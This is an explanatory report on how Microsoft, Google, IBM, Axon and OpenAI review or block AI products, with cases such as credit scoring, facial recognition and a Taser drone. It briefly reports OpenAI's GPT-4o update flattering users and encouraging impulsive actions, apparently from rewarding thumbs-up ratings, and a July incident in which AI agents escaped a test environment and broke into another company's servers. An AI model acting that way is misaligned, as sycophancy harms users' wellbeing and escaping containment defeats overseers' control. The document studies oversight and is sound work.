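The Sensitive Uses Panel debated the product for more than two years and consulted Smith, according to Reuters' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (September 2021), which drew on an interview with Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's head of responsible AI. The panel approved a full release in February 2021 on the conditions that Microsoft verify the consent of the person whose voice a customer wanted to copy and that a team including trained champions approve each purchase. Microsoft later described further controls,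 including a technical check that the speaker was actively taking part. According to the 2025 report, the service was still available only to approved customers, who could not use it to impersonate political figures in a way that might mislead the public.

Here the review found the problem before the public did, and it delayed a product that Microsoft could have sold. The account comes from Microsoft's own staff, so we can't tell from it how close the panel came to refusing, or how well the consent checks have worked. But two years is a long time to hold a finished technology back from full release, and most of the ethics staff described earlier had no comparable power.

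### A police department and its patrol cars

In April 2019, Smith said publicly that Microsoft had turned down a California law enforcement agency that wanted facial recognition in its officers' cars and body cameras. Officers would have scanned the face of anyone they pulled over and compared it with a database of suspects. Claims Journal (2019) reported that Microsoft concluded this would lead police to hold innocent women and members of minorities for questioning more often, because the system had been trained mostly on pictures of white men. *Governing AI* later attributed the decision to the sensitive use review. The reviewers considered the use premature because the technology performed poorly in uncontrolled settings and no laws yet governed it.

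The training module describes what may be the same case, without naming the agency. An employee reported three proposed uses of facial recognition: identifying drivers at traffic stops, checking prisoners in, and confirming their identity as they moved around the prison. The Aether working group considered each use separately. It refused to support the use at traffic stops, and the customer dropped it. It allowed a trial of the two prison uses, on condition that people kept control of the system, the agency trained its staff, and the agency came back to Microsoft before extending the trial.

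The working group could therefore refuse one use without losing the customer, which probably makes a refusal easier to accept. A Microsoft employee caught this project, and the review stopped it before anyone was scanned. But part of the reviewers' case came from outside researchers, who had already shown that facial recognition misidentified women and minorities more often. Smith mentioned a second facial recognition deal that Microsoft had declined, which Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft turned down facial-recognition sales on human rights concerns* also records.

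### Cloud services for Israeli military intelligence

The third case concerned the Israeli military's use of Microsoft technology. The Associated Press published an investigation of it in February 2025. On 6 August, in a joint investigation, the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, to store vast numbers of intercepted phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank.

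Microsoft had already looked into the matter and said in May that it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. After the Guardian's report, Microsoft (2025) hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct a formal review and said that its standard terms of service prohibited storing data from mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September, Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The review had found preliminary evidence that supported the press reports, according to *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025), a Reuters story carried by Dawn.

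The order restricted Microsoft's dealings with the military but did not end them. Human Rights Watch (2025), which wrote to Microsoft with other rights groups, said it covered specific military subscriptions and services, including some cloud storage and AI. SC Media noted at the time that a second outside review of Microsoft's contracts was still under way.

Journalists found the surveillance system, and employees had been protesting Microsoft's work for the Israeli military. The New Arab reported that a dozen employees were fired or arrested after protests. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the sensitive use review had flagged the storage of the calls.

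One likely reason is that, in the 2023 description, a review begins when Microsoft staff help to develop or deploy an AI system that meets one of the three criteria. A customer that rents storage and builds its own surveillance system on it may never give an employee a reason to file a report. Microsoft can then act under its contract with the customer, but only after it learns what the customer is doing. Limited Access reduces the problem for a few sensitive AI services, but it does not cover ordinary cloud storage.

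Stopping a service already in use also achieves less than refusing it at the start. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to a passage reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Microsoft could withdraw its services, but by then the unit had collected the calls and could look for another supplier.

Microsoft has since made it somewhat easier for insiders to report problems. In the year covered by the 2026 report, it updated its whistleblower policy to address concerns about AI. It also gave more support to the staff who build custom products for customers and now submit about 30% of sensitive use cases.

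### The board shared with OpenAI

Microsoft also sells products that run on models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, so Microsoft's internal review covers only part of the process of releasing them. In 2021 the two companies set up a joint review process, run by a Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft (2023) described this process to the British government before that year's AI Safety Summit.

A model that reaches a capability threshold agreed on by the companies must go to the board for review before its first release or before either company puts it into a product. Staff document the risks they found, how they measured them and what they did about them, including the results of tests in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Microsoft then reviews the finished product separately, since a product can have safeguards that the bare model lacks. By October 2023 the board had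 reviewed several models, including GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March of that year. Microsoft's description doesn't explain who sits on the board or what happens if the two companies disagree.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had bypassed the board. In 2022, Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained an unreleased version of GPT-4. Kokotajlo had heard that the board did not approve the test beforehand and, after learning of it, did nothing to prevent a wider release.

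Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. It later told the newspaper that some small trials had included results from an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed these trials in advance but approved them afterwards. Microsoft has therefore confirmed the central claim. Kokotajlo's account of the board's inaction is second-hand and harder to confirm.

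The order of events matters more than the scale of the trials, because users in India were already receiving the model's answers when the board considered whether that was safe. Microsoft's staff may have thought a small trial didn't count as a release, in which case the trigger was badly written, or they may have known that it did and gone ahead anyway. Microsoft has since adopted its own policy for advanced models, in which it promises to pause work when it can't control a serious risk. It closed a separate Ethics and Society team in 2023 but kept the Office of Responsible AI.

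## Which projects have Google and IBM turned down, and how firm were Google's limits?

Google and IBM, like Microsoft, have told journalists about projects that their AI ethics committees refused. The most detailed account is of a credit-scoring system that a client wanted Google to build in 2020.

### A lender's request

In September 2020 a financial services company asked Google Cloud, the division that sells computing and AI to businesses, to help it decide whom to lend to. The client believed AI could judge creditworthiness better than existing methods. Claims Journal (2021), which carried a long version of Reuters' interviews with the ethics chiefs of Google, IBM and Microsoft, reported that Google Cloud expected AI credit assessment to become a market worth billions of dollars a year and wanted a foothold in it.

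A committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers voted unanimously against the deal in October. A credit model learns from past lending, and the committee concluded that it might repeat lenders' discrimination around the world against people of colour and other marginalised groups. Removing race from the data would not necessarily prevent this. If a bank used to turn away most applicants from one neighbourhood, its records would contain few people from there who repaid a loan, and a model could learn to give applicants from that neighbourhood lower scores, even without data on their race.

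The committee had rejected three similar proposals in the previous year, including one from a credit card company and one from a business lender. Tracy Pizzo Frey, Google Cloud's head of responsible AI, and her counterpart in sales were both eager for a general ruling. The committee therefore decided to decline all financial services deals related to creditworthiness until Google could resolve the concern.

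Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) traces the concern back to 2017. In 2019 a second Cloud committee, which reviews products for general sale, decided against a creditworthiness product because it could treat people differently by gender or race, which would conflict with the principle "avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias". The committee reviewed the question again in mid-2020 and reached the same conclusion. The principle was vague, but it helped by giving reviewers a recognised reason to say no. They still had to decide for themselves how much risk of bias was too much.

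The credit policy was a pause. The committee told the sales team that Google Cloud hoped to build credit applications someday, once research on combating unfair bias had caught up. "Until that time, we are not in a position to deploy solutions," the policy read. In its own report, Google describes the pause as lasting until "risks can be appropriately mitigated". Neither statement includes a test that a credit model could pass or identifies who would judge the result. By contrast, the imaginary hiring tool could return to the market when women's recommendation rate reached 80% of men's. A Google salesperson with a new credit deal in 2022 would have had no such figure to aim for, and an outsider could not have told whether Google had met its condition or stopped applying it.

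### What has Google offered lenders since?

The policy was still in force when Google published its 2021 report. Google does not appear to have announced an end to the policy, but the company has since sold a lot of AI to banks.

In August 2026 Google Cloud released a preview of Gemini Enterprise for Financial Services, a set of AI agents for capital markets and corporate banking. Its main agent does research in several steps and cites its sources, according to Payment Expert's *Google Cloud brings Gemini AI agents to financial services* (2026), and Deutsche Bank's first use for it is studying corporate clients' needs. The agent comes with more than 50 "skills", or packaged instructions for particular tasks. Dito's *Gemini Enterprise for Financial Services*, a technology vendor's guide to the product, lists credit risk assessment among them.

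Other companies have built lending tools on Google's general AI services. FF News quoted a Google Cloud executive praising the credit bureau TransUnion for using Google's Gemini models to produce "actionable credit insights". Google Cloud's *Oper Credits*, a customer story about a Belgian maker of mortgage software, says the firm is working on automating credit decisions.

None of this shows that Google broke its policy. The pause covered custom systems that Google Cloud would build for a client, whereas TransUnion and Oper Credits built their own. Assessing a large company's debt also carries less risk of racial discrimination than scoring mortgage applicants. But a biased model that rejects a family's mortgage application does the same harm whether Google built it or the lender's engineers built it with parts from Google.

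Google does restrict what customers may do with those parts. As of September 2024, Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* prohibited automated decisions in areas such as finance. The revised version, Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), bans such decisions only if they significantly harm a person's rights and nobody supervises them. A bank can therefore use Gemini to help reject a loan application as long as a person oversees the decision. This condition is much weaker than refusing the work, and Google has to rely on the bank to follow it.

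### Iced Tea, Lemonaid and the senior council

Inside Google, the committee that refused the credit deal was called Lemonaid, and the one that reviewed general products was called Iced Tea. Kahn (2022) reported in *At Google Cloud, A.I. ethics requires ‘Iced Tea’ and ‘Lemonaid’* that Andrew Moore, who then ran Google Cloud's AI business, thought both names were acronyms, but nobody could remember what they stood for.

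Google divided the work this way because a customer's custom system has one known use, which Lemonaid could judge directly, while a general product has many possible uses, some of which Google would never hear about. Lemonaid turned down a client who wanted to measure how stressed callers to a support centre were from their breathing and tone of voice, because the software might have worked differently for different ethnic groups. Moore's example of a general product was software that checks whether factory workers are wearing safety equipment. Google was wary of building it because an employer could also use it to obstruct a union, and a repressive government could adapt it to track dissidents.

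Lemonaid reviewed deals well before they were signed, according to Frey's *Taking care of business with Responsible AI* (2020). This avoids the late consultation that Ali and colleagues' interviewees complained about. Frey also rejected an ethics checklist for sorting projects into acceptable and unacceptable. Instead, the reviewers used something like case law, with earlier decisions guiding later ones. The credit policy developed this way, after several individual deals were refused.

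Reuters put Lemonaid's membership at about 20 people, while Google's 2021 report describes a deal committee of four senior executives who must all agree. Google may have changed the committee between the two accounts, or Reuters may have included people who only advised it. Under that rule, any one of the four executives can block a deal, at least until someone escalates the dispute.

Disputes and precedent-setting cases went to the Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC), a rotating group of senior product, research and business executives from across Google. The council could order major changes to a project or stop it, according to Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020). In 2018 it backed a proposal from Google Cloud's reviewers not to sell a general facial recognition service. Google later released a much narrower service to recognise celebrities in professionally made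 video. Only vetted media companies could use it, and celebrities could opt out. The council also decided that Google would not publish its text-to-speech models because people could misuse them, but it let Google use the technology in its own products.

The council's hold on emotion recognition shows how a decision at the top affected individual products. In 2020 it held back new services that would infer people's feelings from their faces. Jen Gennai, who led Google's central Responsible Innovation team, told Reuters that people in different cultures associate facial cues with different feelings. Iced Tea then blocked 13 emotions that Google Cloud had planned to add to an image analysis tool, including embarrassment and contentment. In 2021 it also began reviewing the four that the tool had offered since 2015: joy, sorrow, anger and surprise. One option was to replace them with a system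 that would report a frown or a smile without interpreting it. Iced Tea had not yet withdrawn the four older emotions when Reuters published its account. The argument about culture applied equally to the old and new emotions, so Iced Tea probably treated the old ones differently because customers already had them.

Google's image generators better illustrate how a pause can end. In 2022 reviewers worried about fake photographs and demeaning stereotypes, and Google did not release its Imagen model to the public. At first it barred even its own employees from generating pictures of people. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) records that employees were disappointed, especially because other companies' models had no such rule. Researchers then generated 20,000 synthetic faces to test whether a filter could catch photorealistic ones. The filter worked well, so Google allowed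 pictures of people without photorealistic faces. By the end of 2023 it had agreed to offer photorealistic people too, with testing and safety filters. Google based the first relaxation on a test result, which is more than the credit policy required. But competition had helped create the demand for that change, and the test addressed fake photographs but not stereotypes.

### IBM and the fever cameras

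Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a client asked IBM to adapt its facial recognition technology to spot people with fevers and check for face coverings. IBM's AI Ethics Board, a group of about 20 department leaders, declined. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer and the board's co-chair, told Reuters that the board thought manual checks would be enough and intrude less on privacy, because nobody would keep photographs for an AI database.

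The board compared the system with a person standing at the door, concluded that the client didn't need it, and refused the project without finding that the technology was biased or unlawful. Few of the ethics staff who spoke to researchers could have persuaded a product team to drop a project because the client didn't need it.

Francesca Rossi, the other co-chair, described the board's powers in Carnegie Council's February 2022 interview *Can You Code Gut Feeling?* Each business unit had a "focal point" who reviewed proposed work for clients and sent the riskier cases to the full board. The board could approve a project as proposed, approve it with limits on use written into the client's contract, or refuse it. Rossi gave three grounds for refusal: the technology wasn't good enough, the use was wrong, or the client didn't share IBM's values. IBM may have changed these arrangements since.

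Rossi recalled that the board was at first mostly a place for departments to share what they were doing, and that IBM restructured it so that it could make decisions and see them adopted. Its members ran their divisions, so they could carry out its decisions there. They were also responsible for their divisions' sales, which must make it harder to refuse some projects. IBM chose not to have an external advisory board, whereas Google briefly had one in 2019.

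### Can a company's own list of refusals prove much?

Almost everything known about these refusals comes from the people who ran the committees. Reuters relied on interviews with ethics chiefs, and Kahn on an interview with Moore. The interviewees had reason to mention decisions that made the process look serious, but not projects that the committee should have stopped and didn't. Five refusals also don't show what share of projects a committee stops, which could be half or almost none.

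Google's reviews can end in "non-approval", but neither Google nor IBM has published a total for that outcome. In December 2018 Google reported more than 100 reviews, most of which had found the product or deal in line with its principles. In 2022 it reported hundreds of reviews that year and noted that most projects won approval if the team followed the reviewers' suggestions. *An update on our work in responsible innovation*, a Google blog post from the same year, mentions "thousands" of reviews since 2019. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) says reviews had more than doubled, to more than 500, which implies roughly 250 in 2022. That estimate is hard to reconcile with thousands since 2019, unless the figures count different things.

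Frey argued in 2020 that publishing every decision would break Google's privacy commitments, and that it was unnecessary because people can trust a process they understand even when they disagree with its results. Privacy is a good reason not to name a bank that asked for a credit model, but Google could still publish a yearly count of projects approved, restricted and refused without identifying anyone.

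Some refusals may also have suited the business. A discriminatory credit model could have brought lawsuits and bad publicity to Google as well as the lender. A general policy saved the sales team from pursuing deals that the committee kept rejecting, which may be why the head of sales wanted one. IBM announced within months of the fever-camera request that it was discontinuing its face recognition service, so it may have lost little by declining one more customer.

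The credit case is still fairly good evidence that Lemonaid had stop authority. Google Cloud wanted a share of what it expected to be a large market, but the committee turned down four clients in about a year, and the resulting policy went to the staff who would otherwise have sold the product. If Google had only wanted a good story, it could have stopped at one refusal. But we don't know what would have happened if a powerful executive had insisted on the deal. None of these accounts, at Google or IBM, describes a senior executive arguing for a project and losing.

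### From Project Maven to the removal of the weapons limit

Google's best-known limit came after its employees protested in 2018 against its contract with the US Department of Defense for Project Maven, which used AI in military drone surveillance. Google did not renew the contract, and in June of that year its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the company's AI principles.

The principles had two parts. The first gave seven aims, such as being socially beneficial and avoiding unfair bias. The second listed four kinds of AI that Google would not design or deploy:

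- technologies likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons, and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help someone to do so;
- surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms";
- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

The second part came much closer to setting firm limits than the first, but it still left much to judgement. Google could build something with a material risk of harm if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The limit on weapons had no such exception, but it depended on a technology's "principal purpose". It isn't clear that this limit would have ruled out Project Maven itself, since software that analyses drone footage may be used to choose a target or just to watch a road.

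The surveillance limit was even harder to apply. In 2022 Google's reviewers tested a framework for it, in which they assessed a system's purpose and users, and then the safeguards it needed. They found that countries often disagree about what counts as surveillance, and that some governments were looking to companies to set the norms that the companies were supposed to follow.

The list also did not ban military work in general. In *A Vanishing Act*, an essay for the non-profit All Tech Is Human, Donig notes that Google was one of several companies sharing a $9 billion cloud computing contract with the Department of Defense.

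On 4 February 2025 Google removed its list of AI applications it would not pursue. In *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, Love, Solon and Alba (2025) compared the new page with screenshots of the old one and found the whole passage gone. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google replaced it with a commitment to "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" in line with social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Fortune (2025) reported that when a journalist asked about the change, a Google spokesperson pointed to a company blog post that did not mention the old promises.

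The post, Google's *Responsible AI*, gives reasons for revising the principles. In it, James Manyika, a senior vice-president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, argued that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that governments and standards bodies had since published frameworks that companies could follow. They also pointed to a global competition for leadership in AI. They wrote that democracies should lead, and that companies that share democratic values should work with governments on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

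Under the revised principles, Google judges each project by whether its benefits substantially outweigh its potential risks. The 2018 principles included the same test but ruled out weapons whatever the benefits. A reviewer who objected to a weapons project in 2019 could therefore point to a published rule. After February 2025, the reviewer had to persuade colleagues that the risks were too great, and they could reply that national security was a benefit.

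Critics objected that the new text was vague. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), from a US privacy group, called the change a broken promise, and a letter to Google from Senator Markey's office criticized its "vague language". Donig went further, arguing that if Google could drop its limits overnight by deleting a web page, "they never really were constraints in the first place."

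Google could answer that its 2018 list ended with a note that the list "may evolve", and a company has good reason to reconsider a rule when the technology and the world have changed as much as they did in those years. The argument about democracies supports working with democratic governments on defence, which Google was already doing under the old limits. But it doesn't justify having no fixed limit on weapons, when Google could have narrowed the old one or allowed named exceptions.

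Donig's verdict is also too sweeping. For more than six years the list limited what Google's sales staff and engineers could propose, and the company's reviewers wrote guidance for applying it. It did not constrain the executives who could change it, because Google had not promised to give notice of a change or to get anyone else's consent. Once those executives changed their minds, the projects it had ruled out became possible again.

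### Who can stop a launch at Google in 2026?

Google changed its review structure as well as its principles. In 2022 it moved the central Responsible Innovation team into its compliance office. In 2023 it began to merge AI reviews with the process it uses to manage all its business risks. By February 2025, according to Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), executives with expertise in responsible AI were examining test results, safeguards and remaining risks before deciding whether to launch.

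Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes separate review routes for models and for the products that use them. A Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases, and Google also tests models against its Frontier Safety Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities. Experts review product risks centrally, and some products also go to a forum for their type of application. The AGI Futures Council sits above both routes and is made up of senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. It gives "perspectives and recommendations" on the long-term risks and benefits of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks). As described, the council is advisory, although its members have plenty of power in their other roles.

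The new structure has advantages over the old one, because it makes clear which body must approve a model and covers far more launches than a few committees could have discussed one by one. The ATRC, which in 2022 still made the final decision on new applications that might affect several products, isn't named in Google's list of governance forums. Iced Tea and Lemonaid aren't named either, though one or both may survive among the unnamed forums for particular applications.

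Lemonaid's work would be the easiest to lose in a system built around launches. It refused the credit-scoring request while it was still a proposed deal, before Google had signed a contract or built anything to launch. Google's 2026 description of its forums mentions no review of custom work at that stage, for either banks or militaries.

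## What happens when reviewers can be ignored, overruled or dismissed?

The committees at Google and IBM could refuse a deal because senior executives accepted their decisions. Axon, the American company that makes the Taser stun gun and most US police body cameras, had an AI ethics board with less formal power. Its members were academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials who served as advisers, and for about four years Axon often took their advice. In June 2022 its chief executive, Rick Smith, went ahead without the board, and most of the members resigned.

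### Axon's Taser-armed drone

The board had influenced Axon's products. In 2019 the company kept facial recognition off its body cameras on the board's advice, and it also withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media sites.

The board then spent more than a year considering a drone armed with a Taser. Axon proposed a narrow pilot in which police would use the drone only where it might save an officer from having to fire a gun. In the spring of 2022 the board voted 8–4 against the pilot, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). The members knew Axon could run the pilot anyway, so they also set out the controls it would need, and they began writing a public report.

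On 2 June, less than ten days after a gunman attacked an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas, Smith announced that Axon had started developing the drones for what was now a different purpose, stopping mass shooters. They would be stationed inside schools and other public places and linked to AI surveillance. Smith had promoted the idea since at least 2019, as Fortune (2022) reported, but the board had never reviewed it. In *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (The Markup, 2023), Barry Friedman, a law professor who had chaired the board, said "I begged Rick not to go public" without the consultation that the board's operating principles required.

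Nine of the dozen or so members resigned on 6 June. Axon halted the project the same day. MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) quoted Smith as saying the announcement was intended to "initiate a conversation".

The members had joined knowing that they could only advise, and they had stayed when Axon rejected their advice before. They resigned this time because Axon had also broken its promise to consult them. Their resignation achieved in a day what their vote had not. But a board can resign only once, and the threat of resigning works only if the company fears the publicity.

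Axon never published any conditions for resuming work on the drone. In September 2022 it set up a new advisory council, led by one of its own executive vice-presidents, to review a limited number of products a year. The Markup found no public reports from the new council, and Axon appeared to have removed the old board's reports from its website. In 2023 the company bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker, and said it was still exploring the armed drone as a research concept and had no such product for sale.

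In June 2026, the digital rights group EFF still described the drone as paused, but warned that another company, Campus Guardian Angel, planned to test drones in schools in Georgia and Florida that could crash into an attacker or fire irritants. It also quoted the chief executive of the drone maker Skydio, who had called it "ultimately misguided" to write policies against uses such as arming military drones. In November, Roebuck (2026) reported in *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police in U.S.* that Axon would become the only distributor of Skydio's drones to police in the United States and Canada, in a deal worth $1.2 billion. The deal gives Axon a much larger drone business than it had when the board voted, though it is not a plan to arm the drones.

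Axon has also returned to facial recognition. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that could match faces against a watch list of about 7,000 people. About 50 officers took part, and staff checked the matches later at the station. In the Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*, Smith called this "early-stage field research" and said the technology had become much more accurate. Friedman wanted Axon to publish evidence of the improvement, since the board had objected in 2019 that the technology was too unreliable. The board's advice had kept facial recognition off the cameras for six years, a substantial result for a body with no formal power, but Axon alone decided when the objection no longer applied.

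### Google's outside council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in the spring of 2019 and closed it after little more than a week, before it could give any advice. Its eight members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi and Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,300 people signed a petition to remove James, calling her views "anti-LGBTQ and anti-immigrant", and another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. Google told ITPro that the council "can't function as we wanted" in the current environment (*Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week*).

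Google's council, which had planned to meet four times a year, collapsed before reviewing a project, so we can't tell whether Google would have followed its advice. Axon's board had years to earn the company's trust and lost its influence in a dispute over a product, whereas Google's council lost employees' trust because of who its members were.

### Why did OpenAI release an update that its testers doubted?

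In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A week later OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), in which it was unusually frank about an internal disagreement.

OpenAI ran automated tests on such updates to measure skills like mathematics and coding, and ran safety tests that could block a launch. It also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with reactions to the old one. Experienced staff talked to the model in what the company informally called "vibe checks".

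The automated tests looked good and the trial users liked the update, but some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. They worried about its tone and style, but did not specifically report sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily). OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than these vague concerns and went ahead with the update.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The new version endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI recognised that this could harm people's mental health. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

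OpenAI's Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk for some time. But none of the tests before launch measured sycophancy, so no test result could prompt staff to apply that principle.

The user trial was also a poor substitute for such a test. OpenAI suspects the problem came partly from a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward agreeable answers. It judged the trial by the same kind of ratings, and if people like being flattered, such a trial will probably favour a flattering model.

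Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and the user trial over the staff who had tried the model. OpenAI largely agreed, calling the launch "the wrong call", and added tests for sycophancy. It had previously used its tests for problems such as deception and hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) mainly to track progress, but it changed its launch rule so that such problems, and faults in a model's personality, could block a launch. It also committed to acting on human judgement even when user trials looked good.

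This is an improvement because a tester with a doubt can now point to a rule. But the account doesn't identify who decided to launch, or who can block the next update if testers and product managers disagree. A separate policy sets out OpenAI's formal decision rights more clearly for the most dangerous capabilities.

Testers probably have vague doubts about many updates that turn out to be harmless. But OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and taking a week or two to find out what the testers had noticed would hardly have disrupted that schedule.

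### When the reviewers lose their jobs

The GPT-4o testers failed to persuade OpenAI. Other people who raised ethical or safety concerns have lost their jobs, although their employers usually gave a different reason.

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI research team until December 2020. Managers had told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru set conditions for doing so, including learning who had objected to the paper, and offered to agree on a leaving date if Google didn't meet them. Google refused and ended her employment at once. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while Gebru said she had been fired. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff the paper had ignored relevant research and its authors had submitted it too late for a proper review. Gebru's colleagues replied that Google often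 approved papers at very short notice. In February 2021 Google also dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, for what it called violations of its code of conduct and security policies.

The newsletter Platformer reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had eliminated its Ethics and Society team during a round of 10,000 layoffs, after reducing it from about 30 people to seven in autumn 2022. The team had helped product designers apply the company's AI principles, and former members thought Microsoft had become more interested in getting OpenAI's models to customers quickly. Microsoft replied that it was still investing in responsible AI and had expanded that work elsewhere. Its Office of Responsible AI kept the power to review sensitive uses, but the company lost people who could have improved products before they needed that review.

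The most recent dispute is at OpenAI, which dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the beginning of October 2026. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported the news on 2 October. A week later, OpenAI publicly defended the dismissals, according to Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company accused the three of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

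Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that he replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

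In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had acted within "the working norms of the time". They argued that if conduct that was normal a month earlier could now lead to sudden dismissal, their former colleagues could only guess what was allowed. They also denied being the source of a leak to the press.

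Both sides could be partly right. Employees can follow the usual practice in their office and still break a written policy, especially if managers have tolerated the practice. OpenAI has good reason to protect sensitive information, such as details that would help someone attack its systems. But an outside investigator will learn little if employees are afraid to answer questions. To judge the dispute, an outsider would need to see the policy and the messages to METR. OpenAI has not been specific about what the researchers did.

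The effect on other employees may matter more than the loss of three people. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who described the Bing trials in India, had already told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI. In late October 2026, twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

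### How could a company make its board harder to ignore?

Schuett and colleagues wrote their guide to AI ethics boards partly in response to the failures at Google and Axon. They analyse options without testing them, but several address what went wrong there.

The first choice is the board's legal form. Members of an internal board are employees. They understand the company and can easily get information, but management has power over their careers. An external board is more independent. Meta pays for its Oversight Board through a trust, which funds a separate company that contracts with the board's members. Meta provides the money several years in advance, so it can't easily cut the budget after a decision it dislikes. The separation is incomplete, though, because Meta appoints the trustees.

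Whether people trust the board depends on who is on it, as Google discovered. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special committee with enough time and expertise choose the first members, who would then choose their successors. Members also need time to do the work. Axon's board met officially only twice a year, with informal contact in between, and Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting attended. A board that meets twice a year can advise on a long-running project like the drone, but it could not have followed the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI released and withdrew within a week.

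An outside board also depends heavily on the company for information. Management may withhold a document, send it late or bury the important part in a long report, sometimes without meaning to. Schuett and colleagues recommend that boards check what management provides against other sources, such as internal auditors and trusted employees. Some board members could also attend project meetings. After the dismissals at OpenAI, employees might reasonably want written permission before speaking to such a board.

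A contract that binds a company to an external board's decisions can still allow the company to override them. In one version that Schuett and colleagues describe, the company's directors may override the external board only if they reach the same majority as it did. Under such a rule, two-thirds of Axon's directors would have had to vote for the pilot to reverse the external board's 8–4 decision against it. The external board must also be able to call its own emergency meetings. If only management can call one, a chief executive can announce a new product before the board can discuss it.

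The last choice is how members can lose their seats. Schuett and colleagues would allow removal only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct, and never because of a decision the member had made. This would help, but when Google and OpenAI dismissed staff, both gave reasons unrelated to the staff's opinions. For the protection to be credible, someone other than the reviewer's managers would need to decide whether the stated reason was the real one.

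### Should reviewers have a veto?

Most companies don't go nearly this far. The management researchers Yokoi and Wade (2023) found companies reluctant to give a veto to boards made up largely of outsiders. Some of this reluctance is a wish to keep control, but there are also serious arguments against a veto.

A veto causes delay, and a company that waits for its reviewers may lose customers to one that doesn't. The company can limit the delay by sending only certain projects to review and giving the reviewers a deadline. But if a project goes ahead automatically when the deadline passes, a team can win approval by handing over its documents late.

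Competition is harder to deal with, because a single company can't make its rivals wait too. Research on human embryonic stem cells offers a partial precedent. *Building Data and AI Ethics Committees* describes how the US government restricted funding for this research in 2001 without setting ethical rules for it. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, convened experts to write guidelines, which led research institutions to set up oversight committees that no federal law required. Technology companies could likewise agree on a common form of review, although they compete for revenue more directly than universities do.

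Over-caution is a more difficult objection because its harm is hard to see. If reviewers approve a dangerous product, its victims may complain, but people whom a blocked product would have helped will probably never find out. Axon estimated that police could have used an armed drone instead of lethal force in 57% of the fatal police shootings it analysed. If that estimate were even roughly right, the eight members who voted against the pilot might have helped prevent a trial of something that saves lives, and the four who voted for it would have had the better case.

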